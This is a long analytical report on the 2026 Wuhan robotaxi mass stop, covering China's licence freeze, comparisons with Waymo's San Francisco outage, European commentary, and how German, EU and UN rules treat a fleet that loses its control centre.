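The interruption seems to have reduced the number of rides. Li put total rides at over 22 million as of April, and Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives over 23 million in August. Even allowing for rounding, the service added fewer than two million rides in between. It had provided 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, and at that pace it would have added about two million in May and June. With the August results, Baidu (2026) announced that Apollo Go was further strengthening its safety, but gave no account of the outage.

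On the same day, 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice that passengers accept when they order a car. According to FintecDaily, the notice describes the technology as still being tested and verified. It lists network faults, broken communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers voluntarily accept by ordering a ride. The notice is more cautious than Baidu's advertising to its European partners, which described a "10-layer safety redundancy". The list is not an admission about the night of 31 March, since a lawyer could have drafted it without knowing anything about that night.

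### San Francisco, December 2025

Many reports compared the Wuhan outage with the power cut in San Francisco three months earlier. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls the American event similar but less dramatic. In both cities robotaxis stood in the road waiting for help, though the causes differed.

The trouble in San Francisco began outside Waymo's fleet, when the traffic lights and mobile network went down. Too many of the company's cars then sent remote staff requests for confirmation at once. In *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, Gioino (2026) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at 800 to 1,000 cars and reports that they blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles.

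The reports from Wuhan mention no power cut or dark traffic lights. As far as anyone has said, the Apollo Go cars were driving in ordinary evening traffic on roads they used every day. That makes Wuhan the worse design failure, because a Level 4 car should manage without help in those conditions. San Francisco is more worrying in another way, because a power cut, storm or earthquake can put out the traffic lights, overload the network and send ambulances onto the streets within the same hour, so that robotaxis need the most help when nobody can give it.

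In San Francisco, clearing the cars fell largely to the city. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that police officers and other responders increasingly had to move the cars themselves. She said they were becoming "default roadside assistance" and that the city considered this untenable. Police in Wuhan also had to help clear the cars, but Baidu's staff worked alongside them.

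Waymo has since sent its cars a software update, according to Gioino. An update can make cars ask for confirmation less often, which shortens the queue of requests during a power cut, but it cannot keep a mobile network running. The two companies differ most clearly in openness. People outside Waymo know roughly why its cars stopped, so they can assess whether the update addresses the cause, while nobody outside Baidu and the Chinese authorities can do the same for Wuhan.

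### The review of 14 April

China's national authorities reacted in two steps, only one of them public. On 14 April, two weeks after the outage, three ministries held a joint meeting on road tests and pilot services for automated vehicles. The departments that took part were the first equipment industry department of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the traffic management bureau of the Ministry of Public Security and the transport services department of the Ministry of Transport (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

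The ministries told local authorities to inspect their own test programmes and to find and correct the main problems. They also asked for closer supervision of the whole testing process and better preparation for emergencies. They announced a future system for assessing the maturity and safety of the technology at national, local and company level. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Ministry of Public Security* (2026), an entry in a database of technology rules, adds that the ministries were planning rules on liability, and lists the measures as still under deliberation.

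The ministries avoided naming Baidu. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) refers only to "recent safety events". The link between the order and Wuhan comes from Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). The timing gives little reason to doubt that link, but the wording allowed the authorities to respond to the outage without commenting on its cause.

None of these accounts mentions a technical requirement aimed at a mass stop, such as making cars clear the lane when they lose their connection or making operators prove that one server failure cannot halt a fleet. The ministries announced inspection, supervision and emergency planning. They left each city to decide what counted as a problem, so cities that had spent years attracting robotaxi companies were supposed to judge their own work.

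China was already preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems. The industry ministry published the draft in February and closed the consultation on 13 April, the day before the meeting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026). The draft therefore cannot be a response to the Wuhan outage, although the ministry still had time to change it.

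### The freeze

The second step became known on 29 April. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), another Bloomberg story, published by The Star, reports that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles. Bloomberg's sources were not authorised to speak publicly, and the ministries did not answer its questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Later events support the report, but the text of the order is not public, so its exact terms are known only second-hand.

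According to Bloomberg's sources, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand into new cities. Services that already had licences could continue. Pony.ai said its cars in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were running normally and preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan. WeRide, another Chinese robotaxi company, was still operating across more than 1,000 square kilometres. But Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended while local authorities investigated.

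Baidu may have briefly restarted that service in the first days of April, but the sources conflict. Customer service confirmed on 1 April that Baidu had stopped taking orders throughout the city, yet Wang's article quotes customer service as saying that operations had resumed, and TechNode reported on 2 April that the service was gradually returning.

The freeze limits the size of any future mass stop by keeping fleets from growing, but it does little to reduce the risk from existing fleets. Pony.ai's and WeRide's cars also depend on control centres, and they kept driving throughout, with only the local inspections checking whether they could fail in the same way. The freeze makes more sense as a way to allow time for the review.

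Regulators had already stopped approvals for several months in late 2024, also because of Apollo Go in Wuhan, but that time to calm residents who feared for taxi drivers' jobs. Investors seem to have expected another temporary halt. On the day of the report, Baidu's shares fell by up to 3.9% in Hong Kong, and those of Pony.ai and WeRide by around 2%.

### Licences and cars return

The review ended in late June, according to Bloomberg's story of 24 July, and some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta, Uber's partner for the planned tests in Munich. Momenta announced on 21 July that it could start road tests in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026).

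Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, cautions that Momenta's permit did not mark a general end to the restrictions. The permit covered only tests, not a commercial service without a safety driver, and each city still had to complete its own safety evaluation before allowing new trials. The freeze had lasted nearly three months.

Local rules were hardly stricter afterwards. Shenzhen had just revised its own, dividing its roads into tiers and encouraging tests with nobody on board. Bloomberg reports that the city had also lowered the barriers for new companies and was considering opening its whole territory to robotaxis. In Hangzhou, the ride-hailing company Cao Cao Mobility began tests without safety drivers in July, with staff monitoring the cars remotely, according to OECD's *Cao Cao Mobility Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Hangzhou* (2026). The authorities may have learned something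 from the review that reassured them about remote supervision, but if so, they did not share it, so European regulators cannot rely on their conclusion.

Baidu's cars quietly returned to Wuhan, and residents posted videos of them from early July. Some had safety drivers inside. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技 reported that passengers could order rides again in three districts: Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone. Service was still patchy later that month. FintecDaily cites users in the development zone who completed their trips and others in Caidian who could place an order but got no car. The cars kept mostly to suburban roads and avoided the busy centre. A stopped car does less damage on a quiet suburban road, so this reduces the harm from another outage whether or not Baidu has fixed the cause. By then the company had also begun road tests in London.

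China's parliament took up a revision of the road traffic safety law on 25 August. Under the draft, as FintecDaily summarises it, an automated vehicle would have to pass a test on following the traffic rules before it could be registered for the road. If it broke those rules while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the offence, unless the company could prove that the automated system had nothing to do with it. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) presents the bill as a result of the outage, but that summary was also written by software. The outage may have sped up the bill, but China had been working towards national rules for automated vehicles since at least 2020.

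The burden of proof would help in a case like Wuhan, where the company holds nearly all the evidence. The compliance test would help less, because a car can follow every traffic rule on a test course and still stop in the fast lane when a server fails.

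## How commentators in Europe read the outage

The most detailed European commentary on the Wuhan outage appeared the next day, 1 April 2026, on The Next Web, a technology news site founded in Amsterdam. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* says that an age of "mass fleet failure" has begun. It also quotes comments made to the BBC by Jack Stilgoe, professor of science and technology policy at University College London. Stilgoe said that driverless cars may be safer on average than human drivers, but that Wuhan had shown they could "still go wrong in completely new ways".

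Other European coverage was thinner. *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan*, on the German technology site heise online, reported the facts without opinion. San Vicente (2026) returned to the subject in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, published on the French site Numerama on 23 July, when China was issuing permits again. In the teaser, the site asks readers whether they would trust the cars after about a hundred "out of control" vehicles caused chaos. That description is odd because the cars' fault was that they stood still. On 24 June, the news agency AFP mentioned the stalled cars in one sentence, as part of a list of mishaps, in *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (The Star, 2026).

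Writers in North America and China made several of the same arguments as The Next Web, often more bluntly, though they knew no more about the cause of the outage.

### A single point of failure

The Next Web's main point is that a centrally managed fleet can suffer "correlated failure", which engineers call common-cause failure. A fault in a shared system can create hundreds of hazards in the same minute, compared with one when a driver falls ill at the wheel.

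Commentators outside Europe named a more specific cause. In the United States, Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) blames centralised cloud systems for making robotaxis especially vulnerable to shutdowns. In *When AI Gets the Power to Gridlock a City*, Feng, a Chinese software founder, warns that with central control through the cloud, one car's failure may put a whole city at risk. The piece appeared in Feng's blog series "Cloud-Exit", so the Wuhan outage fit an argument that Feng was already making. In *Mass Robotaxi Shutdown Hits China, Reveals Centralized Control*, the Forbes contributor John Koetsier argues that there must be a single point of failure somewhere, because a few random software crashes could not stop hundreds of cars at once.

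That inference is sound, because a hundred unrelated breakdowns in one city on one evening are very unlikely. But the shared component need not be the control centre. It could be a mobile network, a map or a software update, and a second control centre would not fix a bad map. Koetsier's figures are also doubtful. He puts the number of stopped cars at about 500, five times the traffic officer's minimum, while McDee (2026), in *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis*, mentions reports of up to 200. If the lower figures are right, much of the Wuhan fleet may have kept running, which does not fit the idea of a single switch that turns everything off.

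The Next Web also overstates its case when it calls this a risk with no analogue in conventional transport. A signalling fault can stop every train on a railway line. Robotaxis are unusual because they stop on roads shared with other traffic, rather than on a separate track as trains do.

The Next Web's comparison with Waymo is weaker still. It says Waymo has "safety drivers available remotely" while Baidu's fleet is fully driverless, and calls this the difference between inconvenience and entrapment. Both companies ran cars with nobody at the wheel and had staff in a control centre to help them. Smith saw a remote driver at work in Baidu's Wuhan centre in 2025, with more direct control over the car than Waymo gives most of its staff. In San Francisco, the rush of requests to Waymo's remote staff left cars standing in the road. Remote help can itself fail, so having it cannot be what makes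 one outage mild and another bad.

The usual reply to this argument is that central oversight also lets an operator find and fix faults quickly. Waymo's record gives this some support, because the company has corrected faults across thousands of cars in a way that would be impossible with human drivers. After the San Francisco power cut, it sent its cars an update that made them proceed more decisively at dead traffic lights. It also recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven into closed motorway construction sites, AFP reported.

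The Wuhan outage gives the reply much less support. On 9 July, a hundred days after the outage, FintecDaily reported that most of Baidu's Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks. The authorities may have kept them there long after the engineers had finished, but outsiders cannot tell. The channel used to send a repair to every car can also spread a fault to all of them. An operator can limit that danger by sending each update to a few cars first and waiting before updating the rest.

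A robotaxi fleet has single points of failure, including its control centre, but removing the centre would be foolish because cars that got stuck could not call for help. How the cars behave while the centre is unreachable matters more.

### Why the cars did not pull over

The Next Web reported that the cars "did not pull over" and did not activate an emergency protocol. The first claim matches what witnesses saw, but the second is probably wrong. The same article mentions that the hazard lights were flashing, and stopping may itself have been the protocol.

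According to a Chinese account that FintecDaily published in July, the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. FintecDaily gives no source, and Baidu has not confirmed the explanation. If it is right, the cars behaved as designed, and the criticism applies to the design.

Defenders of the design can answer that stopping may be safer than driving on with a fault. This is true of some faults, such as failed cameras, since a car that cannot see should not cross two lanes of an expressway to reach the hard shoulder. It is a poor defence for a lost data link, because the car can still drive itself.

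Two passengers saw different explanations on their screens. Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on the Third Ring, saw a message about a "network issue". The passenger whose car stopped after turning a corner saw one that The Republic, an American newspaper, translates as "Driving system malfunction". If the second message was accurate, the stop in the lane is easier to excuse. But it may have been a stock message that appears whenever a car stops unexpectedly, and two screens out of at least a hundred are too few to establish what stopped the cars.

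China's standard-writers have meanwhile taken a position closer to the critics'. According to FintecDaily, the version of the mandatory safety standard that they completed on 16 June requires a car to cope by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The February draft may already have contained this clause, so it is not necessarily a response to Wuhan. The clause would prevent manufacturers from using a lost connection as an excuse, but it would not clearly prohibit cars from stopping in the lane, since the car must follow a "reasonable" strategy and a manufacturer could argue that stopping there is reasonable.

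The demand that robotaxis pull over would be hard to meet on some London streets. In The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), black-cab driver Phil Farrelly describes a traffic jam near Tower Bridge in August. Two autonomous cars had met face to face on a one-lane road, and neither could get out until their safety drivers took over. Such a street has no roadside to pull over to. Steve McNamara, the head of London's taxi association, complained to AFP that the cars wait until the road is completely clear before they pull out, so that in parts of London one would be "sitting there until Christmas Day". McNamara has a commercial interest in criticising robotaxis, but if he is even partly right, such a car would also have trouble crossing a busy lane to reach the kerb.

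A car that has lost only its connection in a narrow street would often do better to drive on to the next place with room to stop. "Pull over" is a fair summary of what the cars should have done on Wuhan's expressways, if they had somewhere to go, but it is too crude as a general rule.

### Late explanations and missing ones

The Next Web and heise online both noted that Baidu had not commented. The complaint was weak at that point, because a company should not guess in public why its cars stopped, and the police had at least given a preliminary cause by the next morning.

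The complaint has grown stronger with each month since, because Baidu had still published no cause by early September, while Waymo had been far more open about San Francisco. Baidu's American partner Lyft went ahead in Europe without waiting for a public explanation. In June, Lyft's head of global growth, Jeremy Bird, told AFP that tests of Baidu's cars in London would start "in the coming weeks", ahead of a launch later in the year. Lyft may have learned the cause privately, but the people who share the road with the cars would still not know it.

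Passengers need a different kind of explanation, and much sooner. DM News' *Robotaxi Gridlock*, a British driver's blog, describes the riders as "trapped" by a system that had stopped working. heise online was more accurate, reporting that they could get out unaided. A passenger on an elevated expressway faces a hard choice between staying in the car and leaving it, and bad advice could be fatal. An unkept promise that staff will come in five minutes is also a form of bad advice, because a passenger who believes it will wait in a car that may be hit from behind.

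However, police reported no injuries. That makes the outage less serious than a fatal crash and is a fair objection to calling it a disaster. The cause should still be explained, because the same fault could injure people another time.

Robotaxi companies have a strong motive to say little about their failures. Philipp Kampshoff, a transport specialist at the consultancy McKinsey, told AFP that they "know they are just one bad accident away from getting serious pushback", and concluded that safety must be their absolute priority. The same fear can also persuade a company's lawyers that it is safest to say nothing. As long as disclosure is voluntary, an operator can avoid giving its critics material by not describing its failures in detail. European authorities that want explanations will probably have to make them a condition of the permit.

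### Rules for one car, averages over many

The Next Web concluded that existing regulation developed around defects in single vehicles and mistakes by drivers, and was not designed for fleets that fail together. Bamboo Works, a business site that covers Chinese companies, similarly wrote that one malfunctioning robotaxi is a product problem, while a hundred stopped in traffic begin to look like an infrastructure problem. In China, an analyst whom Wang interviewed also asked for clearer rules and more robust backup systems.

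The Next Web does not name any European rule that falls short, so its claim is a suspicion that needs checking against the German, EU and UN rules. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule can require every car to reach a stable stop when something fails, and a hundred cars that each obey it can still block traffic.

European critics of robotaxis have also often focused on incidents involving single cars. TaxiPoint's *Driverless chaos?* summarises a list of incidents that Paul Brennan, chairman of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association in London, published in the association's newspaper. One car drove through a police cordon at a murder scene in Harlesden, and another went the wrong way through the Kingsway tunnel. Brennan did not mention Wuhan, although it would have supported his warning about congestion better than either incident. His best question, what to expect once the safety drivers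 now in many of the cars are gone, also applies to Wuhan.

The strongest defence of robotaxis is their average safety record. The Next Web concedes that they may well be safer than human drivers over millions of miles. At a festival in London, Waymo's product director, Saswat Panigrahi, said its cars had 13 times fewer serious accidents than human drivers, AFP reported. The figure is Waymo's own and covers only its own cars. Even if it is right, it does not show Londoners how safe Baidu's cars are, because Baidu uses a different system. Seb Dance, London's deputy mayor for transport, was unconvinced by such figures in general. TaxiPoint quotes him as saying that developers are "at pains to point out the good statistics" although much work remains.

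A robotaxi fleet could injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still block a city one evening a year when many of its cars stop at once. Crash statistics would mostly not include these stops.

Faults that stop a whole fleet are also harder to measure than crashes. A thousand cars that drive for a year supply a thousand car-years of evidence about crashes, but only one fleet-year of evidence about these faults. If mass stops happen at random, at an average rate of one a year, a fleet has a 37% chance of getting through any given year without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one a year, a regulator would have to watch the fleet for three years without a mass stop, and adding cars would not shorten the wait. Few services have run at scale for long enough to provide such evidence. A regulator therefore has to examine how the system is built, or cut the connection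 in a test and see what happens.

### Clearing a hundred cars

The harm from a mass stop depends heavily on how fast somebody can clear the road. Tech Brew complained of the "lack of a clear contingency plan" for such an event. An example with invented numbers shows what a plan would have to deal with.

Suppose 100 robotaxis stop in traffic, and the city and the operator can send out 20 crews. Each crew needs 30 minutes to reach a car and move it. The crews clear 20 cars every half hour, so they need two and a half hours to clear them all. If only ten cars stop, the crews can clear the road in half an hour.

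The table extends the example, always with 20 crews. The last column shows the combined time that all the cars spend standing in the road.

| Cars stopped | Last car moves after | Total time in the road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 car-hours |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 10 car-hours |
| 50 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 45 car-hours |
| 100 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 150 car-hours |
| 200 | 5 hours | 550 car-hours |

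Once there are more stopped cars than crews, the obstruction grows much faster than the number of cars, because most cars have to wait for a crew to finish elsewhere. A hundred cars cause 30 times as much obstruction as ten.

The example also assumes, in the operator's favor, that crews can travel freely through a city full of stopped cars. If traffic jams stretch each job to 45 minutes, the last of the 100 cars moves after three and three-quarter hours. In Wuhan, police and staff reached the last passengers in the early hours of the morning, at least three hours after the first call.

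The largest number of cars that may stop together is therefore the number of crews multiplied by the time the city is prepared to wait, divided by the time a crew needs per car. With 20 crews, a one-hour wait and 30 minutes per car, the limit is 40 cars.

A permanent cap on the whole fleet, low enough for tow crews to clear the road within an hour, would probably leave the service too small to pay for itself. Skogsmo and Beiker's interviewees thought a robotaxi business needs at least a few hundred cars. Clearing a fleet of 300 within an hour would take 150 crews, and no company would keep that many on standby for an event that may never happen.

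It makes more sense to limit how many cars can get stuck in traffic at once. If 80 of the 100 cars can reach the roadside by themselves, crews can clear the other 20 from the lanes in half an hour. Dividing the fleet between separate servers also limits how many cars a server fault can stop, but it doesn't help with a bad update sent to every car. A remote restart would be better than either measure, since all the cars could move off at once without a crew. Central oversight would be most useful here, unless the restart command has to travel over the failed link.

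A limit on the number of cars should also apply to the total that share a driving system, whichever app the passenger used. Uber and Lyft both planned to run Baidu's cars in London, and Lyft intended to start with 50, according to The Next Web. If Uber brought 50 as well, a cap of 50 per company would still allow 100 cars to stop for the same reason.

London has a small cap for now. In a statement of 5 August, the London Assembly's transport committee noted that Uber and Wayve had approval for up to 15 vehicles, on trial for a year and with a licensed driver at the wheel. The driver can move the car if the system fails, so even a complete failure should be over within minutes. Without the drivers, five recovery crews on call would take an hour and a half to clear the same 15 cars.

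The committee did not expect Transport for London (TfL) to consent to full autonomy at that stage. It had discussed foreign experience with experts from San Francisco and Oslo, and many robotaxis have stopped in at least San Francisco. Neither the committee nor TfL is on record as basing the limit of 15 on the Wuhan outage.

### Who holds the switch

If one fault can stop a hundred cars by accident, somebody might do the same on purpose. Koetsier made this point in North America, writing that a single point of failure is a safety concern and also a political one, depending on how one thinks about "who controls that infrastructure". The Next Web and heise online did not raise it in their reports on Wuhan, though both mentioned Baidu's plans to expand abroad.

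Europe does depend on foreign suppliers. University of St. Gallen's *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026* (2026), published in May, counts three Chinese robotaxi companies active in Europe: Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu's Apollo Go. WeRide and Apollo Go have launched pilot projects in Switzerland. (Mobileye, the Israeli company named in the title, competes with all three.) In Britain, the foreign companies met protests for a different reason. Morning Star's *Concerns raised about congestion and job losses from rollout of robotaxis* (2026) describes a demonstration by drivers who feared for their work as the government opened bids to American and Chinese operators.

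The Wuhan outage is weak evidence of a security threat, since the police spoke of a system failure and did not suggest an attack. It does show how much disruption a hostile command could cause. An attacker could do this by misusing an ordinary safety function, because operators must normally be able to order their cars to stop.

Every operator, including European ones, is exposed to hacking. A criminal who broke into a British company's control centre could strand its cars as thoroughly as one who broke into Baidu's. The risk from ordinary hacking depends more on the quality of a company's defences than on where it is based.

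Nationality also matters because a government can press a company within its reach to stop a fleet, hand over camera recordings or withhold updates. This concern applies to Washington as well as Beijing, since Waymo is American. Nationality can also affect the investigation of a failure. If Baidu's cars stopped in London, British investigators would want the server records, some of which might be in China. After the months of silence that followed the Wuhan outage, they would have little reason to expect a quick answer unless they had secured access beforehand.

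The British government has so far answered such worries in general terms. Connick (2026), a deputy director at the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, promised "robust safety, security and regulatory oversight" in a letter to the London Assembly in July. Local control could give inspectors a way to check such a promise. Under its agreement with Baidu, the American company Lyft was to manage the cars' daily operation in Europe, so its staff there could also have their own means of moving them. An authority could then ask the operator to cut the connection to the foreign supplier and show that local staff can clear the cars from the road.

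## What German, EU and UN rules require when a fleet loses its control centre

In Germany, a driverless car that loses its data link must bring itself to a stop. If a control centre failed and 100 robotaxis lost contact, all 100 would have to stop, and no German provision limits how many may stop at once. After the Wuhan outage, The Next Web suspected that existing rules suit defects in single vehicles but not failures across a whole fleet. This is largely true of Germany, although the authorities have powers they could use against a mass stop.

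None of these provisions began as a response to the Wuhan outage. Germany's parliament passed the country's rules for driverless cars in 2021, and the transport ministry added ordinances in 2022 and 2025. The EU's regulation on automated driving systems dates from August 2022, and the European Commission amended it on 3 March 2026, four weeks before the outage.

### The duty to stop

The basic German duties are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). The original act dates from 1909, but the sections on driverless cars took effect on 28 July 2021, according to a ministry draft of a later ordinance (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, 2024). *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), an analysis that parliament's research service completed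 on 28 May, still lists the duty to stop as current law.

Under section 1e, a car must have sufficiently stable radio links, especially to its technical supervision, the person who monitors it from outside. If that link breaks, or if someone accesses it without permission, the car must put itself into a minimal risk condition.

Germany defines that condition more strictly than SAE International, whose definition expressly includes a stop in the current lane. In Germany, the car must stop in as safe a place as possible ("an einer möglichst sicheren Stelle") and switch on its hazard lights. It must take account of the traffic and ensure the greatest possible safety for passengers and everyone else on the road.

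Several of the cars in Wuhan stopped in the fast lanes of an expressway. Stopping there would be very hard to defend under the German definition if the cars had lost only their connection, but it might be lawful if the fault had also disabled the driving software. A German authority would therefore need to know what had failed before deciding whether the stops were lawful.

The act does not specify how long a connection must be gone before it counts as broken. Suppose a server fails and restarts after 90 seconds. The whole fleet may stop if the cars wait only 30 seconds before looking for a place to stop, while none will stop if they wait two minutes. But a longer wait also leaves the cars unsupervised for longer. The manufacturer has to choose a waiting time and persuade the approval authority that it is reasonable.

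It is also unclear whether every control centre failure would trigger the duty. A mobile network outage plainly breaks the radio link, but if only a server in the control centre crashes, the car may still have a radio link and yet be unable to reach the technical supervision. A literal reading of the act might then let the car drive on. However, the link is there to reach the technical supervision, so a reading based on the act's purpose should require the car to stop.

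A third case is a fire alarm that empties the control room while all the computers keep running, so the car detects no fault. The car's keeper, usually the fleet operator, must then ensure that somebody supervises the car.

The ordinance that implements the act, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), also requires an emergency driving function for cars that have a defect. After braking from its normal speed, such a car may move only at walking pace with its hazard lights on. At 6 km/h, it would need four minutes to reach an exit 400 metres away. This limit probably applies when a car's modem breaks, but it should not apply when a server fails, because that is not a defect in the car. Two cars that have lost contact could therefore have to leave the same road at very different speeds.

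### Getting the cars moving again

A car can stop on its own but may need its control centre to start again. Under the ordinance, a car without a steering wheel and pedals can leave the minimal risk condition only when the technical supervision initiates the move. For every kind of car, the supervisor must first examine what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and must record the result.

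This is sensible for one car with a strange fault, but it could create a queue after a mass stop. If 100 cars were waiting when the link returned, and five supervisors needed three minutes to examine each one, releasing them all would take an hour, even though every car had stopped for the same reason. The ordinance has no procedure for examining a shared fault once and then releasing the whole fleet.

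German law makes an exception for cars that endanger traffic or obstruct its flow. Somebody must remove the car from the road without delay, and the supervisor examines the stored data afterwards. This is the German provision that fits Wuhan best, because it puts clearing the road first. It refers to transporting the car away, so its drafters probably had a tow truck in mind. It is uncertain whether an operator could comply by restarting the cars remotely.

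The duty to remove cars also includes no capacity requirement. An operator need not keep a set number of recovery crews or prove that it can clear a given number of cars within an hour.

The car must have controls for manual driving. At walking pace, a person may operate it by remote control from outside, no more than six metres away. Driving it any faster requires a driver's seat. A crew therefore has to reach every car that needs to be moved manually, and on an expressway somebody may have to walk beside a slow car in fast traffic.

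The technical supervision must also contact the passengers immediately when a car enters the minimal risk condition, and take any steps needed for traffic safety. In Wuhan, one passenger called customer service repeatedly without getting an answer. A German operator that left passengers alone like this would break the act, unless it could argue that contact was impossible. The act does not expressly require a separate telephone line for when the main link fails, but one would be a cheap way to meet this duty.

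A related weakness is that the ordinance sets qualifications for staff but no maximum number of cars per supervisor. A supervisor needs a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. Assistants need at least three years of experience with vehicles or traffic, and their yearly training must end with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. An operator with one well-qualified supervisor for 50 cars may still be able to handle an ordinary day but not a failure in which all 50 need help at once.

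Liability law gives operators only part of the incentive they need to prepare. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the keeper is liable for injuries and property damage even when not at fault. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and technical defects generally do not qualify. If somebody crashed into a stopped robotaxi, the operator could face a claim. But the rule would not cover the main harm from a mass stop, because a hundred thousand people who lose an hour in a traffic jam have suffered neither injury nor property damage.

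### Approving the car and the area

A German robotaxi needs an operating permit for the vehicle, an approved operating area and registration. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, issues the permit. An authority of the federal state usually approves the area, but a federal road company decides for motorways and other roads under federal management.

To get the permit, the manufacturer must submit a safety concept that identifies dangerous situations and shows how the car's equipment would react to a fault in each. Testers must then check every one of these situations, at least in a simulation and under at least three sets of conditions. They may also deliberately cause faults in the equipment.

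The KBA could use these rules to examine the loss of a control centre. It could cut a car's connection in the fast lane of a test track and see where the car stops. It could also insist that the manufacturer treat a server failure with 100 cars on the road as a separate dangerous situation. The ordinance does not require that, however, so a manufacturer that considers only single cars could pass every test even if its fleet would block a city when the server failed.

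Approval of the operating area is a better point to deal with the loss of a control centre, because the authority examines actual streets. The keeper marks the area on a map and must prove that somebody can switch off the driving system and authorise manoeuvres there at all times ("zu jeder Zeit"). The authority may approve the area only if the car can handle it on its own, the roads are suitable and the service does not impair the safety and flow of traffic.

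The assessment of an operating area excludes unforeseeable circumstances, and an operator might argue that the failure of its own control centre is one. That argument might have had some force before 2025, but it is weak after the incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan. An operator can foresee that its servers will fail at some point, even if it may not be able to predict the day.

A single approval can cover several cars of the same design, but the suitability test refers throughout to "the vehicle". An authority could approve 20 cars and later another 200 on the same reasoning, since each car handles the area as well as the one before. The test does not expressly require the authority to consider how many cars could stop at the same time.

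The authority can attach conditions to the approval at any time if they are necessary to keep the requirements met. The ordinance gives a temporary ban on passengers as an example. A city worried about a mass stop could press for a condition requiring the operator to demonstrate a backup link or to clear a certain number of cars within an hour. A city that does not issue the approval itself has a right to be consulted but no veto.

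Conditions would probably differ from one federal state to the next. The ministry's 2024 guide to approving operating areas is only a recommendation. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, a February 2026 position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, calls for an updated and binding version. Bitkom wants a central body such as the KBA to approve all operating areas in the medium term, and eventually wants approvals harmonised across the EU. It also wants simpler procedures for enlarging an existing area.

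Bitkom wants centralisation mainly for speed, but it also has a good safety argument. If the same driving system runs in Hamburg and Munich, a fault in it can stop cars in both cities, and a central body is more likely to see the connection. The local authority, however, knows better where a stopped car would block the way to a hospital. Simplifying the procedure for enlarging operating areas is riskier, because the same failure has larger effects once a service has grown.

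The ordinance's daily checks cover the vehicle but not the control centre, on which all the cars depend. Before each day's service, the keeper must carry out a test drive and check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, electronics and sensors. A complete inspection is due every 90 days. The keeper must also provide suitable rooms and computer systems for the supervision, but the ordinance does not expressly require a backup centre.

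### Finding out what happened

If German authorities asked for the data, they would have a better chance than the public in China of learning what caused a mass stop. Section 1g of the act requires the keeper to store data on each car when a supervisor intervenes, an accident or near miss occurs, the car swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, or operations are disrupted. The data include the car's position and speed, its software version, its power supply, the quality of its connection and the commands it received from outside.

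The data on that list would settle several open questions about Wuhan. A sudden drop in connection quality across all the cars would suggest a fault in the network or the control centre. If the connection was good and every car had received the same command just before stopping, investigators would look at whoever sent it. The software versions would show whether only cars with a recent update had stopped.

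The keeper must give the data to the KBA and the local authority when they need it for their work. The KBA can also demand documents from the manufacturer and the keeper, and the manufacturer must give access to software and algorithms on request. These powers apply even if nobody was hurt.

The rules do not clearly require anyone to report a mass stop. The manufacturer must tell the authorities at once if it discovers tampering with the car or with the electronic systems connected to it, but an ordinary server crash is not tampering. The ordinance does require cars to send data directly to the authorities in "certain situations" or after "certain events", but the passage does not name them, and a car that has lost its connection could not send anything until the connection was restored.

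A less obvious rule may also require the keeper to report an outage. The keeper must immediately report changes that affect the conditions for approving the operating area, and one of those conditions is that somebody can switch off the driving system at all times. A control centre that has been down for a day surely counts as such a change. It is less clear whether a ten-minute outage does, and a company that didn't want to report one could argue that it doesn't. Requiring operators to report whenever, say, five cars stop for the same reason would remove the doubt.

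The data provisions also do not require the KBA to publish its findings. It may share data that do not identify anyone with universities and public bodies, including for accident research. People with a legal claim arising from an accident can ask the vehicle's keeper for the relevant records. Section 1g gives no such right to a Munich resident who only wants to know why the ring road was blocked.

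The KBA has the more flexible powers. If it has good reason to suspect that a car no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend the operating permit until the matter is clear. No car under that permit may then drive itself on public roads, which would allow a pause much like the one in Wuhan. The KBA must revoke the permit if operation can impair the safety and flow of traffic, or if danger to people cannot be ruled out.

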